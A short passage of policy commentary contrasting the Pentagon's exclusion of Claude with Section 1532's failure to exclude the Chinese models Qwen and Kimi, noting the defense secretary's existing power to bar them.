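The resulting priorities are odd. The Pentagon has formally excluded Claude, whose American developer accepts military customers but disagreed with the government about how they may use it. Yet Section 1532 does not by itself exclude Qwen or Kimi, whose developers would have to obey Chinese intelligence law. The defense secretary can already exclude both Chinese models without waiting for Congress or for proof of a planted behavior.
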